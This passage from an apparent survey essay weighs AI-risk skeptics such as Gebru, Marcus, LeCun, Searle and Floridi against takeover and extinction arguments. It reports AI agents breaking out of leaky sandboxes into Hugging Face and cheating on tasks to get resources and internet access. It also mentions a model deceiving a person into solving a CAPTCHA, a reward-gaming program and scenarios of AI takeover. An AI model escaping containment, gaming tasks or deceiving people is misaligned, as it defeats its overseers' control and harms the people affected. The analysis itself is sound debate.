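Gebru adds other harms in an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). She complains that companies have taken the work of writers and artists without permission, and that chatbots are addictive and have terrible effects on children. If a chatbot says something dangerous to a child, she wonders whether the company will argue that the chatbot, not the company, said it. She also mentions the effects of data centers on the environment and water supplies. She describes all of these as present harms and wants someone to be held responsible for them.

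The environmental harm is part of a much larger one, climate change. In a podcast interview, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran 2026), Gebru recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI so much, and whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. Musk replied that climate change wouldn't kill every single human, whereas AI could. Gebru evidently meant something broader than extinction by "existential". But even if climate change is existential in her sense, it doesn't follow that data centers are, since they are one source of emissions among many.

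The group has also listed surveillance as a risk for years. In a 2023 article for Scientific American, Bender and Hanna counted it, along with wrongful arrests, among the dangers that already exist. This too is a claim about present abuse, though surveillance of a whole population would be large in scale.

### War and the power of company chiefs

Gebru comes closest to predicting a catastrophe when she talks about war. Her interviewer at The Paper described a military AI system that had wrongly reported nuclear material on a merchant ship. American sailors on patrol were preparing to board the ship when an officer discovered that the report was AI-generated and false. Gebru replied that if such a mistake started a war between two countries, everyone's life would be in danger. She blamed people who describe AI as a "machine god" for persuading armies to rely on it where mistakes are deadly.

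Unlike the other claims, this one allows for mass death, and it requires no understanding, goals or malice from the AI. It fits the stochastic parrots paper well, because the officers who first believed the report were doing what A did with the octopus's messages. Gebru later overstates the incident when she says that two countries almost went to war over it. By the interviewer's account, the patrol almost boarded a ship. Still, she accepts that a false sentence from a language model could set off a disaster, which is more than Bender accepts in her list of present harms.

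Gebru describes people acting on false intelligence. An autonomous weapon that selects its own targets would remove the officer who might catch the mistake, so her objection applies even more strongly to such weapons. She thinks nobody should use these systems in military decisions without thorough verification, and that both the companies and the users should be responsible for the consequences.

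Gebru's most quoted claim of the autumn was about AI company CEOs. On October 1 the American news program Democracy Now! interviewed her and published the interview as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). The news site Truthout ran the same interview, by Amy Goodman (2026), as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. In Truthout's headline the danger is the CEOs themselves, while in the Democracy Now! headline it is that they avoid oversight.

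Gebru's statements support the second reading. She told Democracy Now! that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying for "self-policing", so that courts wouldn't hold them liable under existing laws. President Trump and a group of technology executives had just signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Gebru told The Paper that this was a performance and that people should fear the lack of real regulation more than a fictional existential risk.

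Gebru's claim is mostly not a catastrophic one, because the lack of oversight isn't permanent. A legislature that fails to make AI companies liable this year can still do it next year. She applies her opponents' phrase to people she thinks voters and courts can restrain. It would become a catastrophic claim if she argued that the companies' power could become irreversible, or if unsupervised companies sold armies the kind of system that misidentified the ship. The second possibility follows fairly directly from what she says about war.

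### Why they reject takeover

Bender and Hanna give their main reason in chapter six of *The AI Con*. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quoted the passage in September for readers frightened by talk of an AI apocalypse. The passage describes "Doomers", who fear AI, and "Boosters", who promote it, as two sides of one coin. Both believe that AI's development is inevitable, that the technology will be "both autonomous and powerful", and that it will eventually benefit everyone if people handle it properly. Bender and Hanna reject all of this, and write that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin, and "we'd say even nonexistent".

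The comparison fits some company leaders, who predict both utopia and extinction. It is less fair to people who campaign to stop the development of powerful AI, since they would have no reason to campaign against something they thought was inevitable. A shared belief may also be true. A company that sells a pesticide and a doctor who warns against it both believe that it is potent. The comparison gives readers a reason to be suspicious when a company boasts about how dangerous its product is, but the critics' argument has to rest mainly on the claim about evidence.

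Gebru defended that claim when The Paper asked her about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. She said researchers had trained the models to exploit vulnerabilities and then tested them, and the models did what they had been trained to do. In her view, the researchers' mistake was failing to isolate the test environment, because a proper barrier would have prevented the models from having that access to the internet. She thought it absurd to present this as a superpowerful AI going out of control.

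She made the same point in an interview with WIRED, which Moskovitz (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon. She argued that when a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly, not whether it was sentient or "why it decided to collapse". Gebru has held this view for years. Fortune (2023) quoted her objecting that talk of language models thinking for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool".

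The bridge analogy works for assigning blame, but it doesn't establish that the damage will be small. Badly built bridges kill people, and a badly built dam can destroy a city. Engineers also investigate which part of a collapsed bridge failed, and under which load, so that they can predict the next failure. Someone who worries about losing control of AI could accept everything Gebru says about OpenAI's negligence and still ask how much damage a more capable system would do after an equally negligent test.

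Gebru rejects the idea that AI's current course is inevitable. She dislikes even the phrase "slowing down AI", because it implies that AI can develop in only one direction and that the only choice is how fast. She would like small organizations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. She was encouraged when the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that developers could be more efficient and use older hardware, although DeepSeek still trains large models on huge amounts of data. If the industry took her advice, it would also stop building the general-purpose systems that most worry people who fear an AI takeover.

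### Are today's systems still parrots?

The 2021 description of a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" is hard to reconcile with AI's disproof of a geometry conjecture and the long programming tasks that agents now complete. These achievements look more like the bear problem in the octopus thought experiment, which the octopus was expected to fail because old replies would not help.

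In the same interview with The Paper, Gebru answers that "parrot" means something that repeats without understanding, and that today's models still do this. Companies have added a lot to early models such as GPT-3, but she thinks the underlying mechanism is the same. She says the output may happen to be true, but nobody should count on it, and gives the false report about the merchant ship as an example. When the interviewer mentions former employees of AI laboratories who believe some models may understand, she replies that she gives no credence to anything people from those companies say. She says they should publish their papers, data and code, and wait for other researchers to review them.

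That demand is reasonable when a company makes claims about a model that nobody else can examine, but any competent mathematician can check a proof without seeing the data or the code. The ship is also weak evidence for her view, since people who understand language still invent facts. The risk to a navy depends on how often the system is wrong and whether anyone can tell.

Gebru also goes further than Bender and Koller did. Their argument applies only to systems trained solely to predict text. They argued, for example, that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never shown what any program does when it runs, couldn't learn to execute a program. Colleagues pointed out that the code would include unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller conceded that a system equipped to use those tests could learn some of the meaning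 of Java.

Developers routinely train models by running the programs the models write and rewarding those that pass tests. By Bender and Koller's own standard, this gives a model partial access to the meaning of code. They also discuss learning from conversations labeled by whether the speaker communicated successfully, which resembles training on human feedback. Gebru dismisses such additions, but Bender and Koller thought this kind of training could help a model learn meaning. None of this proves that a chatbot understands "good morning" as a person does.

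A defender of the parrot claim could also argue that proving theorems may not require understanding. Bender and Koller considered this possibility for translation. Some programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any examples of translated sentences. If these became as accurate as programs trained on such examples, Bender and Koller wrote, it might turn out that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Applying this argument to theorems would preserve the claim about meaning but make it much less reassuring, because a system that can prove theorems without understanding them might also be able to break into a power company without understanding what electricity is.

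Most of the harms on the group's list don't depend on the claim that language models are stochastic parrots. A data center uses just as much water whether or not the model understands anything. Prejudiced training data would also be a problem for a system that understood it, as it is for people. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) notes that leaks of personal information don't depend on the text seeming coherent. If machines really could do people's jobs, workers would be in more trouble and the companies that owned the machines would be more powerful.

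Misplaced trust depends more than the other harms on the claim that language models are parrots, because Bender and Gebru explain it by saying readers find meaning in text that has none. But the man arrested over a machine mistranslation of his Arabic post could also have been arrested if a human translator had understood the post and lied about it. The trust is misplaced because the text is wrong and nobody is accountable for it.

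Bender, Gebru and Hanna rely more on the parrot claim, or at least on the belief that AI is unreliable, when they dismiss AI takeover than when they warn of other harms. If AI systems become more reliable, most of the harms the three critics accept will remain and some will get worse, but the critics will have less reason to rule out the harms they reject.

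## Deep-learning skeptics: Marcus's catastrophes and LeCun's dismissal

Bender and Gebru see the unreliability of language models as partly a reason not to fear an AI takeover, but Gary Marcus thinks it is the main reason to expect a disaster. Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, has long doubted that language models will lead to real intelligence. He told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that they had reached a "point of diminishing returns". Yann LeCun isn't worried, though he also considers language models a poor route to human-level AI.

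### Mediocre AI

When Marcus signed the March 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause, some people thought he had changed his mind, because they didn't see why someone who doubted that superintelligence was close would want to stop work on language models. Marcus replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs had not changed. He still agreed with LeCun that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. But he thought that a system could do enormous damage without being anywhere near AGI.

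Marcus called this danger "MAI risk", for mediocre AI. A mediocre system is unreliable, but huge numbers of people use it and it has access to a lot of other software. He argued that power matters more than intelligence, since "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world". Software's power comes mostly from its access to other systems, and companies were quickly expanding that access. Adept.AI had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool, at a time when the models frequently made things up.

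Marcus then described how this could end in mass death. OpenAI had reported that a language model tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. Criminals could use such a model to deceive people on a much larger scale. He suggested that terrorists with language models, perhaps helped by mass propaganda, could bring about a nuclear war or deliberately spread pathogens worse than covid-19. He had "no earthly idea" how likely this was, but he was sure the probability wasn't zero.

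The post offers little evidence for the later steps. It relies on a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which describes a much smaller danger than nuclear war. In the passage Marcus quotes, Europol warns that language models could help people gather information useful for terrorism, and its examples are terrorist financing and anonymous file sharing.

A few months later Marcus gave the news agency AFP a more specific scenario, which appears in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. Someone uses AI to manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates into nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he added. He had declined to sign a one-line statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Some of its signatories were trying to build AGI, and in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*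 (2023) he asked why anyone who believed in that risk would work on AI.

### Low p(doom), high p(dystopia)

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, agreed and put the risk at more than 10% within ten years. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but he also called Coxon's account of the laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*.

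In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) named three catastrophes he considers real risks: AI-generated pathogens, wars started or escalated by AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He saw no sign that anyone had them under control. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he wrote. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity.

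A low p(doom) does not rule out a great many deaths. In another post, Marcus distinguishes it from "p(catastrophe)", the chance of an incident that kills, say, one percent or more of the population. One percent is about 80 million people, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. He considers such an incident much more likely than extinction.

Marcus's estimate of the probability of doom is far below those of some AI executives. In May 2025 he and the podcaster Liron Shapira debated whether it is about 50% or less than 1%, according to the notes for Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*. Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But Amodei's phrase could cover a pandemic that most people survive, which Marcus would count as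 a catastrophe but not as doom, so their estimates may differ partly because they are measuring different outcomes.

"Dystopia" is a vaguer term. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) lists harms including deepfake pornography, phishing, surveillance, threats to democracy and a wave of hacks that some people called "Black October". Most of these are systemic, and Marcus admits that the effect on jobs has been smaller than some people expected. He also worries about what powerful people want. When Musk posted in October that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader", Marcus was terrified that the world's richest man seemed ready to replace humans with machines (quoted in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*).

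### Too unreliable or too clever?

In his case for a boycott, Marcus says people are rapidly giving AI too much power even though it is too unreliable to deserve trust. He insists that the trouble with current and near-future machines is not that they are "too smart". A language model works with probabilities, so it can answer the same request differently on different occasions. Marcus, who has compared such models to bulls in a china shop, describes them as often "spectacularly correct" and at other times "bafflingly wrong", with no way to predict which.

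Unreliability explains some of Marcus's catastrophes better than others. An army might well start a war because it believed a false report from a language model, and an AI agent might misread an instruction and shut down a hospital's computers. But a terrorist who wants to make a pathogen needs accurate advice, so a model that is often wrong about virology would be little help. Fixing its mistakes would make it more useful to the terrorist as well as to everyone else. Propagandists would also prefer a model that does what they ask.

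The 2023 post handles these cases better, because its main concern was how much power people give to a system. The word "mediocre" now fits less well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the anniversary of the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall that by March 2026 Anthropic had found "nation-state-level hacking ability" in its model Mythos. A system can be very good at breaking into computers and still be unreliable about when it does so. Marcus is right that people can worry about this without assuming superintelligence, but he underrates how much of the danger comes from what the models do well.

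### What would end the pause

Marcus wants companies to stop building, "or at least deploying", what he calls *incorrigible AI*, and to stop giving it access to the internet. He means any AI that people can't trust or align with human values. AI safety researchers usually use the word more narrowly, for a system that doesn't let people correct it or switch it off. He expects little from the government, so he proposes that the public boycott generative AI.

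Marcus doesn't want a permanent ban, even on superintelligence. He would end the pause once there were better answers "both technically and politically". Technically, he wants AI that follows instructions reliably and consistently. Developers could find a way to make language models reliable, or start again with determinism as their central aim, so that the same input always gives the same output. He says no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website or broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely.

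The comparison doesn't show that determinism keeps people safe. A route planner can't hack a website because it can't write code or send commands to other computers. Deterministic programs can also be consistently wrong. The Morris worm of 1988 was an ordinary program, and it disabled thousands of computers because its author misjudged how fast it would copy itself. Determinism does make failures easier to reproduce and fix. But a developer can make a language model nearly deterministic by always choosing its most probable next token, and it will still make mistakes.

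A reliability standard would also need a numerical threshold. If agents received a million instructions a day and obeyed 99.9% of them, they would disobey a thousand times a day. Whether that was acceptable would depend on what the agents were connected to, as Marcus's argument about access implies.

Marcus thinks the political effort to regulate AI has gone badly. He testified to the US Senate beside Sam Altman in 2023 and called for a national or international agency to govern AI. He left optimistic, but nothing substantial has come to a vote. If the obstacle is competition with China, he thinks America should make a deal with China. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that in October, after technology executives had agreed to voluntary standards at the White House, Marcus warned that such self-policing leaves infrastructure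 vulnerable and that AI will cost lives.

### Could AI kill everyone?

Marcus argues against extinction mostly on the grounds that humans live almost everywhere, are genetically diverse, and are resilient. If machines tried to take over, he argues, people would fight back, and they might suffer casualties but wouldn't all die. He made this case in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. He introduced the review in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* with the advice "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

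Many forecasters find the argument persuasive. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in an existential-risk forecasting tournament who thought it was perhaps the most common argument there against AI causing human extinction. The article also cites modeling in which many people survive even a global nuclear war.

Being numerous and widely dispersed is a good defense against disasters that nobody is directing. An epidemic slows down when it runs out of people to infect, and fallout decays. Even a disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people. In Scientific American, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, described how his team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. In their 2025 report, they judged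 that nuclear war would be very unlikely to kill everyone, but they could not rule out extinction through engineered pathogens or gases that severely overheated the planet. An AI would have to pursue extinction deliberately, and for a long time, to succeed by either route.

The RAND study therefore supports Marcus about accidents and about most terrorists, who lack the means to hunt down survivors. It supports him less about a capable AI that keeps attacking the survivors.

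Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the AI would need to hunt anyone. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a general reply to people who hope that AI might leave humans alive. It says the most likely outcome is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such minds don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Being spread across the planet doesn't protect people if the AI is using all of it. In the early nineteenth century, billions of passenger pigeons lived across half of North America. People hunted them and cleared their forests without any plan to exterminate them, and the last one died in 1914.

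This is a serious reply to Marcus, but it assumes that an AI could acquire industry on a planetary scale while people were still around to interfere. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defends that assumption by arguing that human-level AI would probably soon lead to systems that far surpass people in economic, scientific and military ability. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks we would be in trouble even if AI systems had only human-like abilities but coordinated against humanity.

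Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that he has never seen anyone who fears this outcome explain with any sophistication how a motive and superintelligence would lead to complete annihilation. People who fear AI often answer that you can predict that a chess program will beat you without being able to predict its moves. That prediction is safe because both sides start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who gives up enough pieces at the start can lose to an amateur, and humanity would begin with all the power stations, factories and armies. But this advantage would protect people only as long as they kept it, and Marcus himself says they are giving machines power too quickly.

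In the same post he concedes that machines will be superintelligent at some point ("though presumably true eventually"). He also qualifies his doubt that they are trying to take over with "at present" and "anytime soon". These are good reasons to doubt that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but they could all stop being true. If they did, he would have to rely on human resilience against an opponent much more capable than any humanity has faced.

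Survival may also be too low a bar, because it would still be an existential catastrophe if a few million people lived on with no way to regain control of their future. Marcus's argument about dispersed populations doesn't make that outcome less likely. He might call it a dystopia, in which case his high p(dystopia) could include part of what other people mean by doom.

### LeCun's reasons for calm

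LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs AMI Labs, which is developing world models for industry (Constantin 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). A world model predicts how an AI system's surroundings will change, including in response to the system's own actions. LeCun thinks that machines need something like this to understand the physical world and that language models lack it.

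LeCun told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also had "zero concerns" about the year's rogue AI incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, and called them "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and escaped because OpenAI's sandboxes were leaky and badly designed.

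LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is hard to accept, because Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. LeCun is more convincing about the sandboxes. But he also says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and a preventable accident should still worry people if the company responsible doesn't know how to prevent it.

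LeCun gave more of his reasons at an event in Seoul on October 12, which the South Korean news site iNews24 covered. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, it only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He also said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He argued that progress will be gradual across many fields, so no AI with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule over people. He thinks developing AI is safer than building jets if suitable safety standards are in place.

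Other leading researchers share his impatience. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but thinks its dominance in discussions of AI does great harm.

LeCun's claim about fine-tuning is more optimistic than anything Narayanan and Kapoor say, since they don't expect a model's refusals to stop determined attackers. His jet comparison is also less comforting than he suggests. Aircraft became safe over decades because investigators studied crashes and governments refused to certify unsafe designs. Marcus could use the same comparison to argue for a pause until AI has similar rules.

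LeCun expects future machines to have goals. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a system that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and then chooses the actions with the lowest "cost". Engineers fix part of that cost in the design, and the machine can't change that part through learning. They could build in objectives such as not hurting people, and the machine would have to plan within them.

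This design would stop a machine from rewriting its basic objectives, but engineers could still build in the wrong ones. The boat-racing program that circled forever to collect points was following the objective its designers had given it. LeCun expects engineers to find and correct such errors as they go, which is reasonable if the early errors are small and visible. But his future machines would have goals in the steering sense, so he can't dismiss the risk of takeover on the grounds that AI has no goals.

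LeCun does fear concentrated power. In a 2023 exchange with Max Tegmark on social media, he accused the heads of the leading AI companies of lobbying for rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and modify. He wrote that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI, which he called a "catastrophe". He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so whoever controls the assistants will greatly influence what people believe. By the definitions used here, this harm is systemic unless it becomes irreversible. Marcus also fears concentrated power, and blames talk of doom for making the companies richer, but he prefers government rules to open competition.

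### Mitchell and Brooks

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, joined LeCun in the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023. They argued against Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, who held that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Mitchell accepted that AI does harm through bias, disinformation and people trusting systems that fail in unexpected ways, but considered the existential threat speculative. She acknowledges that the field has advanced, writing in the TLS (2025) that AI had approached human performance only in narrow areas such as chess and spam detection until deep learning began to change this around 2010.

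Her most distinctive argument is in a 2019 essay for the New York Times. She doubted that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to see that people wouldn't want it to carry out an instruction in a disastrous way. This is a good objection to the worry that an AI will misunderstand its orders, but someone can understand what people want without caring about it, as con artists do.

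Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, shares LeCun's belief in gradual change. In a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting the future of AI, he argued that people would meet many less capable and merely annoying machines before a malevolent superintelligence, and would adapt along the way. He expects challenges, but not sudden ones. In his most concrete warning, from 2025, he advised people to stay at least three meters from a full-sized walking robot because it can injure them badly if it falls.

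### Why the same doubt leads to alarm and to calm

Marcus and LeCun draw opposite lessons from the weakness of language models, but they could both be right because they have different disasters in mind. LeCun is thinking of a machine that rules over humanity, which seems unlikely if the machine doesn't understand the world. Marcus worries about what happens when people connect such a machine to a power grid or believe its output about an enemy.

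They also disagree about how well people will respond. LeCun expects engineers to improve AI step by step, as they improved aircraft, while Marcus thinks the companies have no plan and the government is too close to them to demand one. LeCun's complaints about leaky sandboxes support Marcus's view more than his own.

Each man's remedy suits his own work. LeCun's company depends on continued investment in AI, and a general slowdown could hurt it. Marcus, who sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016, has long favored the rule-based methods he now wants the industry to return to. These interests don't refute either man's arguments, but they are relevant to LeCun's claim that the laboratories' fears serve an agenda.

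If language models became reliable, Marcus could drop his technical objection, but terrorists would have a more dependable tool. Better models would also take away part of LeCun's reason for calm, and he has arguably lost some of it already. He says that AI only reproduces existing knowledge, but he makes an exception for software development, the skill someone needs to hack a hospital or a power company.

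## Philosophers and social scientists who deny machine minds

Marcus and LeCun base their arguments on what today's models do badly, so a better model could change their minds. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought performance was irrelevant. In "What Your Computer Can't Know", his 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books, he argued that computers can't rebel because they have no psychology. Bostrom, also a philosopher, had warned in the book that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity.

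### Searle's argument

Searle relied on a thought experiment he had published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him messages in Chinese. By following the instructions, he produces replies so good that they think he speaks the language, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that computers, like the man, follow rules for combining symbols (syntax) without understanding what the symbols mean (semantics).

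Neither Bender and Koller's octopus nor the man in Searle's Chinese room understands the language he uses. The octopus's replies reveal this when A meets a bear and asks for help, but the man's replies never do. Searle even accepted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behavior of a human brain, as Häggström points out in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* Better models are therefore a problem for Bender and Koller's argument but not for Searle's.

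His review also argued that when a person adds two and two, the addition really happens in that person's mind, whereas a pocket calculator only goes through a series of electrical states that people interpret as addition. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), Searle says there is "no psychological reality at all" to what happens in the calculator.

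His argument about danger has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer only manipulates symbols, which isn't enough to make it conscious.
2. Without consciousness, a machine has no real beliefs, desires or motives.
3. A machine would need a real motive to set out on its own to destroy humanity.
4. Therefore no computer will set out on its own to destroy humanity.

Searle saw no "real danger" that superintelligent machines would turn on people and kill them "all by themselves". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk from superintelligence, quotes and disputes the passage in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). Critics of Searle's view mostly object that a machine's behavior can be dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

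The words "all by themselves" limit the conclusion. Searle found it easy to imagine that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human they recognized. He set no upper limit on the deaths, so he accepted that misuse could in principle cause a disaster of any size, though he didn't say how likely this was. That danger doesn't depend on his denial of machine minds, since conscious robots could kill just as many people. The argument also doesn't rule out deaths from programming mistakes, which don't require a motive.

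Searle's argument also applies only to computers. He compared an artificial heart, which pumps blood, with a computer model of a heart, which doesn't. An artificial brain would likewise have to duplicate whatever causes consciousness in a real brain. He thought people might be able to build one, perhaps from completely different materials. Such a machine could have real motives, so his argument doesn't show that it would be safe.

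### Agency without intelligence

Searle's article also reviewed a book by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information who now directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center. In a letter to the New York Review of Books, Floridi complained that Searle had mistaken him for a believer in thinking machines. He agreed that digital systems can't think or know anything, and called them "no cleverer than a toaster". He was more interested in what these systems can do because people have filled the world with sensors, devices and data. Software can land an aircraft, for example, without understanding what an aircraft is.

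Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, turned this into a theory. A sea wave changes the shore but can't learn to change it differently, whereas ChatGPT can improve its behavior through training. Floridi considers this a new kind of agency, which needs no understanding. "We have liberated agency from intelligence," he wrote. Searle, who also thought that computers lack understanding, had said they have no agency at all, but Floridi uses "agency" for the ability to act successfully and to learn from the results.

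Floridi still agrees with Searle about meaning. In an interview published by Public Seminar (2025), he imagined a person and an AI on opposite sides of a transparent screen, with a million-piece jigsaw puzzle between them. As the AI fits the pieces together, the person sees Raphael's *School of Athens* appear and assumes the AI understands the picture. From the AI's side, all the pieces are white, and it is only matching shapes.

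Floridi has given very different accounts of how large the resulting danger is. In his 2015 essay *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, he called apocalyptic visions of AI "just silly". He said the serious risk was that people would misuse digital technology "to the detriment of a large percentage of humanity and the whole planet". Harm on that scale could be a catastrophe, but he didn't describe one. The harms in his 2023 paper are smaller. They include the trauma of Kenyan workers who labeled harmful content for less than $2 an hour, and the possibility that someone will corrupt the data behind a medical diagnosis.

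By 2025 he was most worried about a few companies that answer only to the market and face too little competition. He compared the likely result to *Brave New World* rather than *1984*, with contented consumers letting companies tell them what to do and whom to befriend. This systemic harm does not depend on his denial of machine minds, because the companies would be at least as powerful if their products understood everything.

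Floridi dismissed extinction because he thought superintelligence was implausible, not because he thought mindless machines were harmless. He argued that nobody knew how to begin engineering superintelligence, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. In the 2015 essay he conceded that if a superintelligence appeared, "we would be in deep trouble", but added that the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

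Floridi's later work weakens this argument. He told Public Seminar that a person and a dishwasher can both produce clean dishes by different methods. If so, engineers may not need to understand the brain to build a machine that plans better than people do. Floridi still compares the idea of a technological singularity to astrology and recommends making fun of it, for example by pointing out that AI struggles with simple tasks, though this will get harder to do if AI keeps improving.

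### Markets, libraries and language models

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) base their view on a theory of society. In their Science article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that people misunderstand large models when they treat them as intelligent agents. A cultural technology, such as writing or print, changes how people pass on information. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, helps large numbers of people coordinate. Large models do both. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. Shalizi (2025), who calls this view "Gopnikism", describes the models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

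These technologies work by summarizing. Buyers can learn what they need to know about a product from its price without learning how it was made. The price is a *lossy* summary, meaning that nobody can recover the omitted information from it alone. A language model is also a lossy summary, of an enormous amount of text.

People can get into serious trouble by relying on a summary that leaves out something important. Central banks reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability that led to the 2008 financial crisis was building. Market prices often leave out the damage from carbon emissions. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be least accurate about rare or new situations. They worry that the models could make culture more uniform and that the models' owners will take most of the gains from other people's work.

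Earlier societies limited such harms with libel laws, deposit insurance and financial regulators, but only after people fought for them. Most of the harms in the article are systemic. Still, Farrell and colleagues say that thinking of AI as a cultural technology "increases rather than decreases" its potential impact, because print, markets and bureaucracies helped transform whole societies.

Farrell and Shalizi give a much deadlier precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated harvests. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi see a similar weakness in language models that a government might use to interpret its ideology. A government could use such a model to work out how official doctrine applies to, say,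 the manufacture of ball bearings, while the model's output obscured facts that don't fit the doctrine. They suspect AI may worsen this kind of failure to see facts, but they don't predict another famine.

This is the clearest example in their work of how an information system without goals can contribute to mass death. It also shows that the danger doesn't come from the absence of a mind. The people in the Chinese bureaucracy knew what a harvest was, but this didn't prevent the deaths, which resulted from a false summary and the power of the officials who acted on it.

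Farrell and Shalizi are less convinced by forecasts that AI will give dictators total control. A government that represses dissent loses much of the data it would need to predict unrest, because people stop showing what they think. Officials who know an AI will assess them can also manipulate the documents it reads. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that nobody really knows whether AI will make societies more vulnerable to authoritarian rule.

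Although they criticized "doomers" in their Science article, Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial system could in principle perceive a changing world, revise its beliefs and invent new goals, since human brains do. They thought existing systems were very far from this, and that simply making large models larger wouldn't help. Their argument about takeover therefore applies to large models and leaves open the risk from later technologies.

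Developers have since made the distinction harder to apply by building agents on top of large models. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (October 2026) extends the cultural view to these agents, calling them a "partly alien coordinating substrate" that is likely to change how culture evolves. Unlike a library catalog, one of the comparisons in the Science article, agents can send messages and make purchases. The history of catalogs therefore offers little guidance about what happens when millions of agents do so.

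### Believing in the machine

Farrell and Shalizi also describe how belief in machine minds can do damage before any such mind exists. One of them asked someone close to DOGE, the Trump administration's project to cut the federal workforce, whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026.

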